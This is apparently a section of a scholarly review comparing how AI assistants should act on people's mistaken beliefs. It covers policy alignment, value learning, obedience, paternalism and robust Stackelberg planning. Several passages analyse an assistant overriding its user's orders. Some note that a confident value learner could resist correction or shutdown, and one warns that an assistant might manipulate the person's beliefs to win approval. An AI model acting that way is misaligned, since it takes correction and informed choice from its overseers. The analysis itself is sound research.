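Let s stand for a complete description of how the world might turn out, and U_H(s) for its utility to the person. Let e stand for everything the assistant has observed, and π(e) = a for the statement that the assistant does a when it has observed e. An assistant that serves actual preferences, which Demski calls a value-learning agent, picks the action a that maximises

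Σ_s P_R(s | π(e) = a) · U_H(s)

A policy-aligned assistant picks the action that maximises

Σ_s P_H(s | π(e) = a) · U_H(s)

P_R stands for the assistant's probabilities and P_H for the person's. Demski reasons that people want a helper to do what they would prefer it to do, and that what they prefer depends on what they expect to happen. A policy-aligned assistant still has its own beliefs, but uses them only to estimate P_H and U_H.

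P_H in this rule is what the person would expect to happen if the assistant, having observed e, did a, so it includes their beliefs about the assistant as well as the task. Someone who thinks a bottle holds gin may also think that a robot with a chemical sensor can identify the contents better than they can. They would then want the robot to refuse to pour whenever the sensor detects petrol, and a policy-aligned robot refuses. If they don't trust the sensor, they would want the drink anyway, and the robot pours it. Policy alignment therefore differs from obedience, because a person can want an assistant to disobey in certain circumstances.

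The rule also spares the assistant some difficult inference. Different combinations of probabilities and utilities can lead to the same choices, and the policy-aligned assistant needs to know only their combined effect.

### A plan that only the assistant likes

In Demski's main example, the assistant has a plan that it expects to have many good consequences, while people expect it to have many bad ones. They agree about which consequences are good. The assistant has to decide immediately, before anyone can test the conflicting beliefs. Suppose success is worth 100 and failure −100, and the assistant puts the chance of success at 90% while the person puts it at 10%. The value learner calculates an expected utility of 80 and carries out the plan, while the policy-aligned assistant calculates −80 and does not. Demski thinks the policy-aligned assistant is right.

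The example leaves open who is right about the plan. If the assistant is right, the person loses a large benefit. Demski's judgement is easier to accept from the point of view of someone who is deciding which assistant to build and can't check its probabilities in advance. He argued that even if an assistant's prior happened to match the real universe, people would have no reason to trust it unless it could explain why its prior was right. They might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. A reader replied that such an assistant would be good enough if it also had the true utility function, even if it couldn't explain itself, but doubted that anyone could build one in practice.

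Demski conceded that the situation is somewhat artificial. A value learner would know that people want to be involved in big decisions about their future, and might set up safeguards long before a crisis. How much this helps depends on why people want to be involved. The value learner counts involvement as a benefit if people value it for its own sake, but if they value it only because it leads to better decisions, a value learner that is sure of its plan expects no benefit from involving them.

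Two more examples come from updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges its actions by the beliefs it started with. In one, a predictor offers a bet on a digit of pi. If the digit comes out one way, the predictor asks the player for money. If it comes out the other way, the predictor pays the player, but only if it thinks the player would have handed over the money when asked. A person who doesn't know the digit may want their assistant to be the kind of agent that pays. An assistant with a million digits in memory knows that it would lose, and refuses. In the other, an assistant starts from a very broad prior with no information about our world, and bargains with beings in universes that it considers more probable than ours.

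One reader objected that all these assistants are simply bad at maximising the true utility function. Demski answered that no agent can maximise utility directly, because it cannot know the consequences of its actions in advance. It can only maximise expected utility, which depends on its probabilities and can be a bad proxy for actual utility.

### Shared tastes, different decisions

The same disagreement can arise in quite ordinary decisions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, start from a standard formula for the value of an act x:

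ν(x) = Σ_s p(s) · u(x(s))

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, x(s) is the outcome of the act in that state, and u is the person's taste for outcomes. If an assistant learns u from the person but uses its own p, it can make different decisions from the person even though they have the same tastes.

The running example is an employee of an online shop who must decide whether to refund a customer immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back to inspect it. Suppose refunding an honest customer is worth 5 to the shop, refunding a dishonest one costs 10, and refusing an honest one costs 5. Inspection costs 2 in postage and always leads to the right decision. An employee who thinks the customer is 90% likely to be honest expects 3.5 from an immediate refund and 2.5 from inspection. An assistant that has seen the customer's earlier claims may put the probability at 30%. It then expects −5.5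 from the refund, −1.5 from refusing and −0.5 from inspection, so it asks for the product back.

Benavoli and colleagues think AI systems should learn ν as a whole instead of modelling a person's probabilities and utilities separately. An assistant that learned ν from this employee's choices would learn both the employee's tastes and the employee's confidence in customers, and would pay the refund. A policy-aligned assistant would also pay it if the employee thought the earlier claims were irrelevant, but not if the employee would want it to take those claims into account. Benavoli and colleagues concede that differing beliefs undermine the guarantees of the off-switch game, including those in their own version. They suggest treating the human and the AI as members of a coalition with different utilities, and leave the details to future work.

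### The winning lottery ticket

A reader of Demski's post argued for the value learner with an example. Suppose the assistant knows the winning lottery numbers, but the owner doesn't realize this and would prefer it not to waste money on a ticket. Explaining would be best, but the assistant can't, perhaps because it found the numbers by running a very complex simulation. The reader thought the assistant should obviously buy the ticket.

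Demski replied that this depends on whether the owner thinks the assistant is well calibrated about lotteries, meaning that its claims come true about as often as its confidence implies. An owner who thinks so will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever the assistant is sure of the numbers, even without knowing that today is such a day, so the policy-aligned assistant will buy the ticket. An owner who thinks the assistant tends to be wrong about lottery numbers has no reason to like that policy, so the assistant won't buy the ticket.

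The policy-aligned assistant would miss the prize only if the owner had almost no trust in it. If a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, an owner who cares only about the average return should endorse the policy as long as the assistant's claims come true more than once in 500,000 times. The owner must trust the assistant much more when a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, as with the plan that only the assistant likes.

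The reader was not fully satisfied, because it still seemed to follow that an assistant with the right numbers and no chance to explain should sometimes not buy the ticket. Demski accepted this for owners who distrust the assistant. He argued that it makes no sense for people to build an AI that acts in ways they have good reason to believe are unreliable. However, his formula uses the person's probabilities whether or not they have good reasons for them, so an owner who distrusts the assistant because of a rumour loses the prize just as one who has watched it fail does.

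In return, people get an assistant that is easier to correct. Demski points out that a value learner can always resist people if it is confident enough that they are irrationally opposing a good plan. A policy-aligned assistant can think its plan is good and still think that people would want it to accept correction. He adds that it might not reach this second conclusion, and suggests designers could require a lot of evidence before it decides people don't want to be able to correct it.

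### Trust and distrust at the tank

In the tank example, the confused user says "press left" but needs the right-hand switch to fill the tank. Outcomes are worth 10 or −10. Suppose the assistant has learned the wiring from a diagram. Let q be the probability the user would assign to the diagram being correct if they knew that the assistant had it and that it contradicted them.

Under the user's own probabilities, pressing right has an expected value of 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, and pressing left has an expected value of 10 − 20q. A policy-aligned assistant presses right if q is above 1/2. For a trusting user whose q is 0.9, pressing right has an expected value of 8, so the assistant fills the tank. For a distrustful user whose q is 0.2, pressing left has an expected value of 6, so the assistant drains it. A value learner that knows what the user wants relies on the diagram in both cases.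 If the diagram is correct, the results are as follows.

| Assistant | Confused user who trusts the diagram | Confused user who distrusts it | User who has the switches right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Left, −10 | Left, −10 | Left, 10 |
| Value learner | Right, 10 | Right, 10 | Left, 10 |
| Policy-aligned | Right, 10 | Left, −10 | Left, 10 |

The table assumes that the assistant knows which user it has. Suppose instead that it knows only that 80% of the people who say "press left" have confused the switches. If they all distrust the diagram, they all want the assistant to press left, so a policy-aligned assistant doesn't need to know who is confused. It follows the order, and four out of five users end up with an empty tank. If they all trust the diagram completely, the confused users would want the assistant to press right and the others would want it to press left. The assistant then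 has to estimate who is confused, just as a value learner does, and presses right. In this example, policy alignment makes the inference easier only when people distrust what the assistant knows.

Whether their distrust is reasonable depends on how often the assistant is right when it and the user disagree. Suppose its diagrams are right 99% of the time, users are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the user is wrong with probability 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, and only the assistant is wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so the assistant is right in about 96% of disagreements. If its diagrams were right only 80% of the time, it would be right in half of disagreements. If the diagrams were any less accurate, a value learner that treated them as reliable would do more harm than one that followed the user's beliefs.

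### Relying on beliefs that may be poor

Demski argues that a policy-aligned assistant can search for plans that people would never have thought of, provided they would approve of the search, so policy alignment doesn't limit the assistant to what people already know. He gives the example of someone who turns scheduling problems at work into formal planning problems and trusts a program to solve them. The assistant runs the program and reports the answers. In general, if a person trusts a method's conclusions more than their own, the assistant can use that method's probabilities, since the person would want it to.

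This moves the problem to the person's judgement about which methods deserve trust. Demski admits that people can easily be wrong about this, and that his proposal does not fully deal with it. He also concedes that people's probabilities are probably incoherent, so an assistant would have to decide which parts of P_H to take seriously, just as a value learner has to with U_H. The assistant may also observe things so complex that people have no opinion about how it should respond.

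The assistant might also change P_H. A reader pointed out that if the assistant explains its plan and the person then approves, it is aligned with something it can manipulate. The person who mistook petrol for gin would welcome an explanation, since it would replace a false belief with a true one. But a misleading explanation could produce the same approval, and the formula alone doesn't specify which changes of mind should count.

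*The pointers problem distilled* warns that an AI that optimises people's estimates of their values could treat suffering as acceptable as long as nobody can see it. Demski's rule avoids the simplest version of this problem because U_H scores the whole state of the world rather than what the person later sees of it. Most people would disapprove of a plan to hide suffering from them if they considered it in advance. But if someone believes that a procedure causes no pain and distrusts evidence to the contrary, the policy-aligned assistant will treat it as painless.

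Another reader suggested a compromise in which the assistant maximises the person's utility using its own beliefs, but asks for clarification whenever the result differs too much from what the person would approve. Demski agreed that people would easily find cases in which policy alignment does badly, but expected them to be harder to find than cases against value learning. He also said he believed in his proposal only as far as he believed in updateless decision theory, which was "not entirely". Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought the choice of rule depended mostly on what probabilities are. He would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the right probabilities if they describe something objective, but might want it to use his own if they express how much a person cares about different possible worlds.

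### How much obedience costs

A simpler way to leave the person in charge is to build an assistant that follows every order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the drawbacks of this approach in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They think a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

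In Milli and colleagues' model, the human orders an action at each step, and the robot carries out either that action or another. Each action has a list of features, φ(s, a), and its reward is θᵀφ(s, a), the sum of the features weighted by θ, which only the human knows. The human is Boltzmann-rational, and a larger β again means more mistakes. To keep the analysis simple, they mostly assume that the steps are independent, so the robot never has to give up reward to learn.

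They compare a blindly obedient robot with robots that estimate θ from all the orders so far and take the action that looks best under the estimate. A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows the current order. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the reward it expects to gain over following that order:

Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, ordered action)]

If the robot's model of the human is correct, its best policy is to act on its average estimate of θ after updating on her orders. Milli and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that this policy is the same as blind obedience only if the human is perfectly rational. A fallible human's orders are noisy evidence of what she wants, and the robot can combine many of them. As its estimate approaches the true θ, Δ rises to its maximum and obedience falls, until the robot follows an order only when it is the best available action.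 When the human makes more mistakes, the robot has more room to improve on her orders but takes longer to learn what she wants.

These results depend on the robot having the right model. Milli and colleagues first consider a robot that is wrong about β, the human's error rate. If it uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the observed orders most probable, the mistake doesn't affect its behaviour. A wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A robot that uses the average estimate can go wrong, because β determines how much it relies on the orders compared with its prior. The maximum likelihood robot also follows the first order it receives, as long as the estimate can be large enough and some possible θ would make that order the best choice.

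Being wrong about what the human might care about is more serious. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, a robot that also tracked irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot that left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a car might track time and tolls but not scenery. If its owner tells it to take the slow coast road, the car can only interpret the order as a mistake and may choose the motorway.

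The remedy relies on how the maximum likelihood robot treats first orders. The robot starts by obeying every order for a trial period, which lasted 10 orders in the simulation. After each order, it checks whether it would have followed that order if it had heard no others. If its list of features is adequate, it should find that it would have followed nearly all of them. If it would have disobeyed too many, it treats its list as probably incomplete and continues to obey. Otherwise, it starts acting on its estimates. In the simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

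The human in this model makes random mistakes, which average out over many orders. Mistakes caused by a false belief don't average out, so a robot that assumes random errors will learn the wrong θ from a user who always confuses the tank's switches. The trial period won't reveal the problem, because some θ explains the orders perfectly. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't Boltzmann-rational and mention models that include false beliefs as future work. Until the robot has such a model, their result that inference does better than obedience is no reason to expect it to improve on a mistaken request.

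### Who may act on another person's mistake?

Philosophers have long discussed when it is acceptable to act against someone's wishes because they are mistaken. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a person about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe. Mill wrote that if there is no time to warn him, they may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought they should warn him and let him decide, because no one else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. He made exceptions for people who are children, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

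A value learner would also stop the walker in the first case. A policy-aligned assistant usually would too, since most people would want to be held back by someone who knew the bridge was about to collapse. The rules differ if the walker thinks the person holding him is a crank. Mill doesn't make his permission depend on the walker's opinion, but he does require that someone has actually established the danger. Demski's example has the same time pressure, but the assistant and the people are confident of opposite things and nobody has settled the question. Mill's argument about the bridge therefore supports the value learner less there than it might seem to.

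Later philosophers developed the idea into soft paternalism. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg argued that others may interfere with a choice that harms only the chooser if the choice is substantially involuntary, or if they need to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. Ignorance of an important fact can make a choice involuntary in this sense. Under this principle, a bartender could take the petrol away long enough to tell the man what it is. If the man understood and still wanted it, the principle would no longer justify stopping him for his own good.

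Economists and philosophers have also used corrected beliefs to define what is good for a person. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour, which may rest on factual errors, from their true preferences. True preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought social policy should aim to satisfy true preferences.

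Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, and answers clear fluids. He asks it this way because an informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. Someone who knows a city perfectly has no use for a map, but would want a lost version of themselves to have one.

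The value learner's rule is similar to these accounts, with the assistant supplying the information, but it corrects less. To help Lonnie, the assistant needs only one fact about milk and his existing wish to feel better. Harsanyi and Railton consider a person who has far more information, which might change the person's basic goals.

David Sobel criticised such accounts in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare all the lives someone could lead, an informed adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some experiences depend on not having had others. A person who remembers many modern lives cannot know what life is like for an Amish person who has never known anything else. Making the adviser forget each life before trying the next doesn't help, since the adviser must eventually remember them all to compare them. Connie Rosati added in *Persons,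 Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much information could change someone's character. The actual person might then have no reason to accept the informed version's advice.

These objections are weak in the petrol and milk cases, where one fact is enough and the person would accept the correction as soon as they believed it. They matter more when an assistant claims to know which career or relationship someone would choose with full information. Rosati, like Demski in the argument about trust, asks why people should accept the authority of a source that merely knows more than they do.

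In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise a similar idea in behavioural economics. Many economists try to remove the effects of error from people's choices and treat what remains as their real preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this assumes each person has a perfectly rational agent inside them, with consistent preferences that psychological errors hide. A cafeteria customer might choose cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She may know all about both and reason correctly, but be more attracted to whatever is more prominent. If so, correcting errors won't reveal which one she really prefers, because she may have no preference that is independent of the display.

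False beliefs about facts are easier to identify than this. The man with the petrol has a stable desire for gin, and anyone can check what is in the bottle. But an assistant that infers utility functions from behaviour will also infer one for the cafeteria customer, and may then treat half of her choices as mistakes. Policy alignment has the same problem, since its formula also contains a single U_H. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the criticism to AI, arguing that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values and that a utility function can overlook the possibility that some values are not comparable.

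### What each rule aligns to

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things an AI could align with. The AI could follow a person's instructions, do what the person intends, do what their behaviour shows they prefer, or do what they would want if they were rational and informed. Gabriel also considers people's interests and moral values, which may conflict with all of these. His distinctions make it easier to see what each assistant at the tank is trying to do.

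An obedient assistant aligns with instructions, so it presses left. An assistant aligned with the confused user's intention would recognise that they said "left" to fill the tank, and would look for a way to fill it. The behaviour of an assistant aligned with revealed preferences would depend on its model of the human. If it assumed that users know what the switches do, it would conclude from "press left" that the user wanted the tank drained. Milli and colleagues' robots learn preferences from orders in this way, though they allow for random mistakes.

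The value learner aims at informed preferences in a limited sense. It keeps the user's desire for a full tank but replaces their belief about the switches with its own. If the assistant's belief is correct, it does what the user would want if informed. If the wiring diagram is out of date, the assistant replaces a true belief with a false one and still calculates that it is doing what an informed user would want.

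Policy alignment aims at what the person currently wants the assistant to do in each situation, including situations they have given no instructions about. It is closest to intention on Gabriel's list, though it doesn't match any item exactly. The policy-aligned action depends on how much the user trusts the diagram. A confused user who fully trusts it would want the assistant to press right, as an informed user would, while one who gives it no weight would want the assistant to press left, as they said.

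## Worst-case policies: planning for the most harmful response a mistaken person might make

An assistant that serves actual preferences must know what a person believes to interpret their request, and a policy-aligned assistant must know it to choose its own actions. Either can do harm if it misreads the person. Researchers who favour worst-case policies expect every model of a person to be wrong somewhere, so they look for a policy that gives an acceptable result however the person might plausibly respond.

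Doctors sometimes plan for the most harmful mistake a patient might make. Suppose one drug works best at the right dose but is dangerous at twice that dose, while another works slightly less well but is harmless at either dose. A doctor who thinks the patient might misread the label can prescribe the safer drug without estimating how likely that is.

In symbols, let H be the set of plausible human responses, and U(π, h) the value to the person when the assistant follows policy π and the person responds with h. The assistant chooses the π that maximises

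min_{h ∈ H} U(π, h)

Decision theorists call this rule maximin. Its results depend heavily on which human policies H includes, and researchers choose these in two ways. Some have the assistant commit to a policy, then include in H every response that a person with false beliefs might think is best. Others start with a set of human policies and prepare the assistant for the worst of them, regardless of the beliefs that led to it.

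### Committing to a plan that a misinformed person will answer

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) uses this structure for an AI and a human who want the same things but disagree about how the world works. Both act at every step and share one reward function, but each has their own transition probabilities, and only the human's may be wrong. The AI knows both sets of probabilities and commits to a policy π₁. The human then chooses the policy π₂ that maximises u₂(π₁, π₂), the total reward the human expects under their own probabilities. The AI chooses π₁ to maximise u₁, the total reward it expects under its own probabilities, given the human's response. If several responses look equally good to the human, the AI plans for the worst of them.

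Their motivating case is a self-driving car whose driver can take over. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the driver overestimates the risk of an accident in the faster lanes. Taking over puts the car in the slow lane and requires effort, which lowers the value of the outcome by 2. The driver expects a value of 6 − 2 = 4 but gets 5 − 2 = 3.

| AI's lane | Real value | Value the driver expects | Driver's response | Result |
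|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | Takes over | 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 5 | Leaves the AI in control | 8 |
| Slow | 5 | 6 | Leaves the AI in control | 5 |

An AI that assumes the driver shares its view of the risks chooses the fast lane and gets a payoff of 3. If it adopted the driver's beliefs, it would choose the slow lane and get 5. An AI that knows what the driver believes chooses the middle lane and gets 8. If taking over reduced the payoff by 5 instead of 2, the driver would expect only 1 from taking over and would tolerate the fast lane.

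The same pattern appeared in the simulations that Dimitrakakis and colleagues ran. In one, a human overestimated the risk of accidents on a multilane motorway. In the other, a human searched for food on a grid while maintaining a shelter, and overestimated how often things would go wrong. AIs that knew the human's model did considerably better than those that assumed the human was right about the world. When the human incurred only a small penalty for overriding the AI, the AI that made this assumption did even worse than the human's erroneous policy, because the human kept intervening. Larger penalties brought results closer to the ideal because the human intervened less. This helped only because the simulations gave the AI a correct model. If the AI were wrong instead, a large penalty would discourage the human from correcting its mistakes.

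Dimitrakakis and colleagues also prove that the loss from ignoring the human's different model is at most proportional to the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, divided by (1 − γ)². Their simulations use a discount factor γ of 0.95, so this division multiplies the difference by 400. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 20, so the bound is informative only when the two models nearly agree.

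Finding the AI's best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The problem is hard partly because the human's choice depends on what the AI has committed to do later. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore use an approximate method that works backwards from the last step. For each state, it keeps one value calculated with the correct probabilities and another calculated with the human's. For each action open to the human, it then finds the AI's best mixture of actions that would make the human prefer that action. It uses the best of these solutions as the plan for that state, then moves one step earlier.

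### How far a false belief can move a choice

The AI in these simulations knew exactly what the human believed. An assistant that knows only that the person's estimates aren't too far off can still limit the damage. Let v(j) be the real value to the person of response j under the assistant's plan, and v̂(j) the value the person expects. Suppose none of these estimates is wrong by more than e. Let j* be the response that is really best and j the one the person picks. Since j looks at least as good to the person, v̂(j) ≥ v̂(j*), and so

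v(j) ≥ v̂(j) − e ≥ v̂(j*) − e ≥ v(j*) − 2e

The person's choice is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one. The factor is 2 because the person can overrate a bad option and underrate a good one at the same time. If the errors all have the same sign, as when someone is too optimistic about everything, they partly cancel, and the loss is less than 2e.

Suppose an assistant can commit to either of two plans. Plan 1 is worth 10 if the person responds well and 4 if they respond badly. Plan 2 is worth 8 if they respond well and 7 if they respond badly. A bad response becomes possible when 2e reaches the difference between the plan's two values. That difference is 6 for plan 1 and 1 for plan 2, so e must reach 3 under plan 1 but only 0.5 under plan 2.

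| Largest misjudgement, e | Plan 1 guarantees | Plan 2 guarantees | Better guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 8 | Plan 1 |
| From 0.5 to just below 3 | 10 | 7 | Plan 1 |
| 3 or more | 4 | 7 | Plan 2 |

When e is exactly 3, the person may value both responses to plan 1 at 7, and the table assumes that they choose the worse one. The assistant needs to know only a limit on how much a false belief distorts the person's estimates, not which false belief they hold or how likely it is.

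That limit is useful for modest misjudgements, such as a driver's exaggerated fear of the fast lane, but it helps little with a complete mix-up. The user who confuses the tank's switches is wrong by 20 about the value of each, so 2e is 40, twice the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The limit then rules out no response, and the assistant must again guard against everything the person could do.

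### Robust Stackelberg equilibria

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study a more general version of this problem, in which the leader and the follower may want different things. The leader commits to a strategy x, which can be a random mixture of its m actions, and the follower has n actions. Their payoffs are u_l and u_f, both between 0 and 1. The leader guards against every response that falls short of the follower's best by less than δ:

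BR_δ(x) = { j : u_f(x, j) > max_{j′} u_f(x, j′) − δ }

In a robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses x to maximise the minimum of u_l(x, j) over all j in this set. The ordinary equilibrium assumes that the follower always picks a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. Setting δ to 2e covers every mistaken choice in the derivation above except one that is exactly 2e below the best. With the strict inequality, plan 1 still guarantees 10 when e is exactly 3.

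Without the strict inequality, a best strategy may not exist. Gan and colleagues give an example in which only one action can earn the leader anything, and it earns 1 if the follower responds well. The bad response to that action is exactly δ worse for the follower than the good one. If the set included responses exactly δ worse than the best, the leader could exclude the bad one by playing another action with some tiny probability ξ, and would earn 1 − ξ. Any smaller positive ξ would be better, but at zero the bad response would be in the set again and the leader would earn nothing. Gan and colleagues prove that, with the strict inequality, an equilibrium exists in every game for every positive δ.

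They also measure how much this protection reduces the leader's payoff. The leader's guaranteed payoff can only fall or stay the same as δ grows. It starts no higher than the ordinary equilibrium payoff and never drops below what the leader could guarantee against any response. How fast it falls depends on the inducibility gap, Δ, which is the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen follower action better for the follower than all the others. When δ is smaller than Δ, robustness lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ.

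The proof shows how a leader can protect itself against a follower's mistakes. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. The leader plays its ordinary equilibrium strategy 90% of the time and, for the other 10%, a strategy that makes the response it wants better for the follower than any other by at least 0.5. On average, that response is now better by at least 0.05, so a follower whose choice is less than 0.05 from optimal will still pick it. The leader loses at most 0.1. Neither the ordinary equilibrium strategy nor the maximin strategy is a safe substitute, since Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both do at least 0.25 worse than the robust strategy.

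In a general Stackelberg game, a follower's tiny error can greatly reduce the leader's payoff, because two responses that are nearly equal for the follower may be very different for the leader. The problem is milder for an assistant whose only aim is the person's good. Its payoff is the person's real payoff, so under any plan, a response that lowers the person's real payoff by at most 2e also lowers the assistant's by at most 2e.

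Gan and colleagues prove that computing the robust strategy is NP-hard in general, even to within 1/(2n) of the best guarantee, where n is the number of actions available to the follower. Their exact method takes time that grows as 2ⁿ, which is manageable when the follower has few actions. They also give a faster approximate method for larger games. If Δ exceeds δ, a simple algorithm gets within δ/Δ of the best guarantee. The hardness proof uses games in which the two players' payoffs differ, so it doesn't show how hard the problem is for an assistant that shares the person's payoff.

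The leader may also have to learn the payoffs from noisy samples. If its estimates of the follower's payoffs are off by at most ε, it can plan for δ + 2ε instead of δ. An assistant's uncertainty about the person's values therefore adds to the allowance it makes for the person's mistakes.

James Pita and colleagues tested a similar idea on people in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games* (2010). In games based on security at Los Angeles airport, 218 people played 2,960 rounds against guard strategies produced by six methods, with varying opportunities to observe the guards' strategy before choosing a target. The best method allowed for slightly suboptimal choices and for a specific false belief: people who have seen little of a random strategy tend to assume that its probabilities are more equal than they are. This method earned the guards significantly more than the earlier approaches. The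 results support planning for human error and suggest that knowing something about the error helps. However, the players were the guards' opponents, so the study can't show how much an assistant would gain with someone it is trying to help.

Gan and colleagues criticise Pita's method for assuming that the follower breaks ties against the leader among choices well within the tolerance, but in the leader's favour at the edge of the tolerance.

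### Groups, and leaders that change their plans

An assistant may also serve a household or a team, whose members respond to each other as well as to the assistant. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) study a leader with several followers, who may settle into any of several equilibria, which are combinations of choices that no follower would want to change alone. Most earlier work assumes the followers will settle into the equilibrium that is best for the leader, but Li, Zhang and Zhu have the leader plan for the worst one. They also allow for approximate equilibria, because a tiny change in the leader's policy can greatly alter which exact equilibria exist.

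One view is that a single follower doesn't pose the same problem, because a follower with several equally good options might as well choose the one that is best for the leader. That argument doesn't cover a person with a false belief, who picks the harmful option because it looks better to them.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that if an AI commits once to a policy and keeps to it, knowing the human's model always lets it do at least as well as assuming that the human shares its own. But *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) shows that a leader who replans during the game can sometimes do better overall with a wrong model of the follower. The leader begins with one belief about how the follower responds, receives another partway through, and replans for the time that remains. The follower's true way of responding stays the same throughout.

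If a leader announces its whole sequence of actions at the start, its opening moves are optimal only as part of the complete plan. If it later abandons the rest, those moves may turn out worse than the ones it would have chosen under a false belief. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that the true belief is best for the remaining time if the game has reached the state a correctly informed leader would have reached, but they consider this condition quite restrictive. They report that the effect can also occur when the leader reacts to the current state, and that it was not negligible in simulated collision-avoidance games.

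This weakens the case for updating a human model in the middle of a task and then replanning as if the assistant had made its earlier moves with the update in mind. An assistant that expects to learn more about the person should allow for its own later changes of plan when it chooses its first moves. None of this justifies giving an assistant a false model, since nobody can tell in advance which false model will help.

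### Preparing for the worst partner in a set

An assistant can also plan for different people without modelling their beliefs. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met or practised with. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, start with a finite collection of partner policies, from which they build a set of scenarios σ. Let β(σ) be the probability that the agent will face σ. They then solve

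max_π min_β Σ_σ β(σ) · U(π, σ)

An average is never lower than its lowest component, so the worst mixture β puts all its weight on the scenarios in which the policy π does worst. The solution therefore has the highest possible guaranteed minimum performance across all partners in the collection. By contrast, a policy that is optimal for one fixed mixture of partners can do badly if the mixture changes. Villin and colleagues also show that the value of this game is the same whether the agent or an imaginary opponent who sets β chooses first.

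The guarantee extends to partners outside the collection if they are similar enough to someone in it. In a game of T steps where no reward exceeds r in size, a partner within distance ε of a training partner can lower the guarantee by at most εT²r/2. The distance measures how much the two partners' action probabilities differ. The bound loosens quickly as games get longer. Over 100 steps, the guarantee can fall by up to 5,000εr, while the total reward is at most 100r. The result is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.02, and real users may differ from simulated ones by much more than that.

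Villin and colleagues tested the method in a cooking game in which two players earn 20 points for each tomato soup they deliver. They trained policies with one group of ten simulated partners and tested them with another. With the new partners, the maximin policy averaged 195.7 points overall and 66.0 in its worst scenario. A policy trained on an even mixture of scenarios averaged 151.4 and 33.6, and one trained only with copies of itself averaged 117.4 and 6.7.

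With the partners both policies had trained with, the maximin policy had a higher average than the evenly trained one, although even training aims at exactly that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the mixture during training made learning easier, as a curriculum would. If so, a better-trained version of the evenly trained policy might have had a higher average, so the results don't show that caution gives up nothing on average. The partners differed in how much weight they gave others' rewards and how averse they were to losses, and none of them was human or had a false belief built in.

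Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, address mistaken requests more directly. They define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says only to take a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave, not knowing that this is dangerous. A cautious chatbot anticipates this mistake and asks the child to take a microwave-safe bowl.

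To find such precautions, Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a game between the AI and a virtual adversary that controls the person's future actions. The adversary can choose only actions that the AI considers plausible given what it knows, which they call allowable actions. Let z be the AI's internal picture of the situation and ℓ(z) a safety margin that becomes negative when a critical need may have been violated. The value of the game is

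V(z₀) = max_AI min_human min_t ℓ(z_t)

The innermost minimum picks out the most dangerous moment in the interaction. If V is at least 0, the AI has a policy that avoids failure whatever allowable actions the person takes. Planning against an adversary doesn't imply that the person is hostile.

False beliefs matter in deciding which actions belong in the allowable set. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could leave out reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while knowing its consequences. The chatbot could then trust an adult who knows the danger of microwaving metal while still guarding against the child's mistake. But if the chatbot wrongly treats the child as knowing this too, it will exclude from the set the action it needs to prevent.

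### Is the assistant too cautious?

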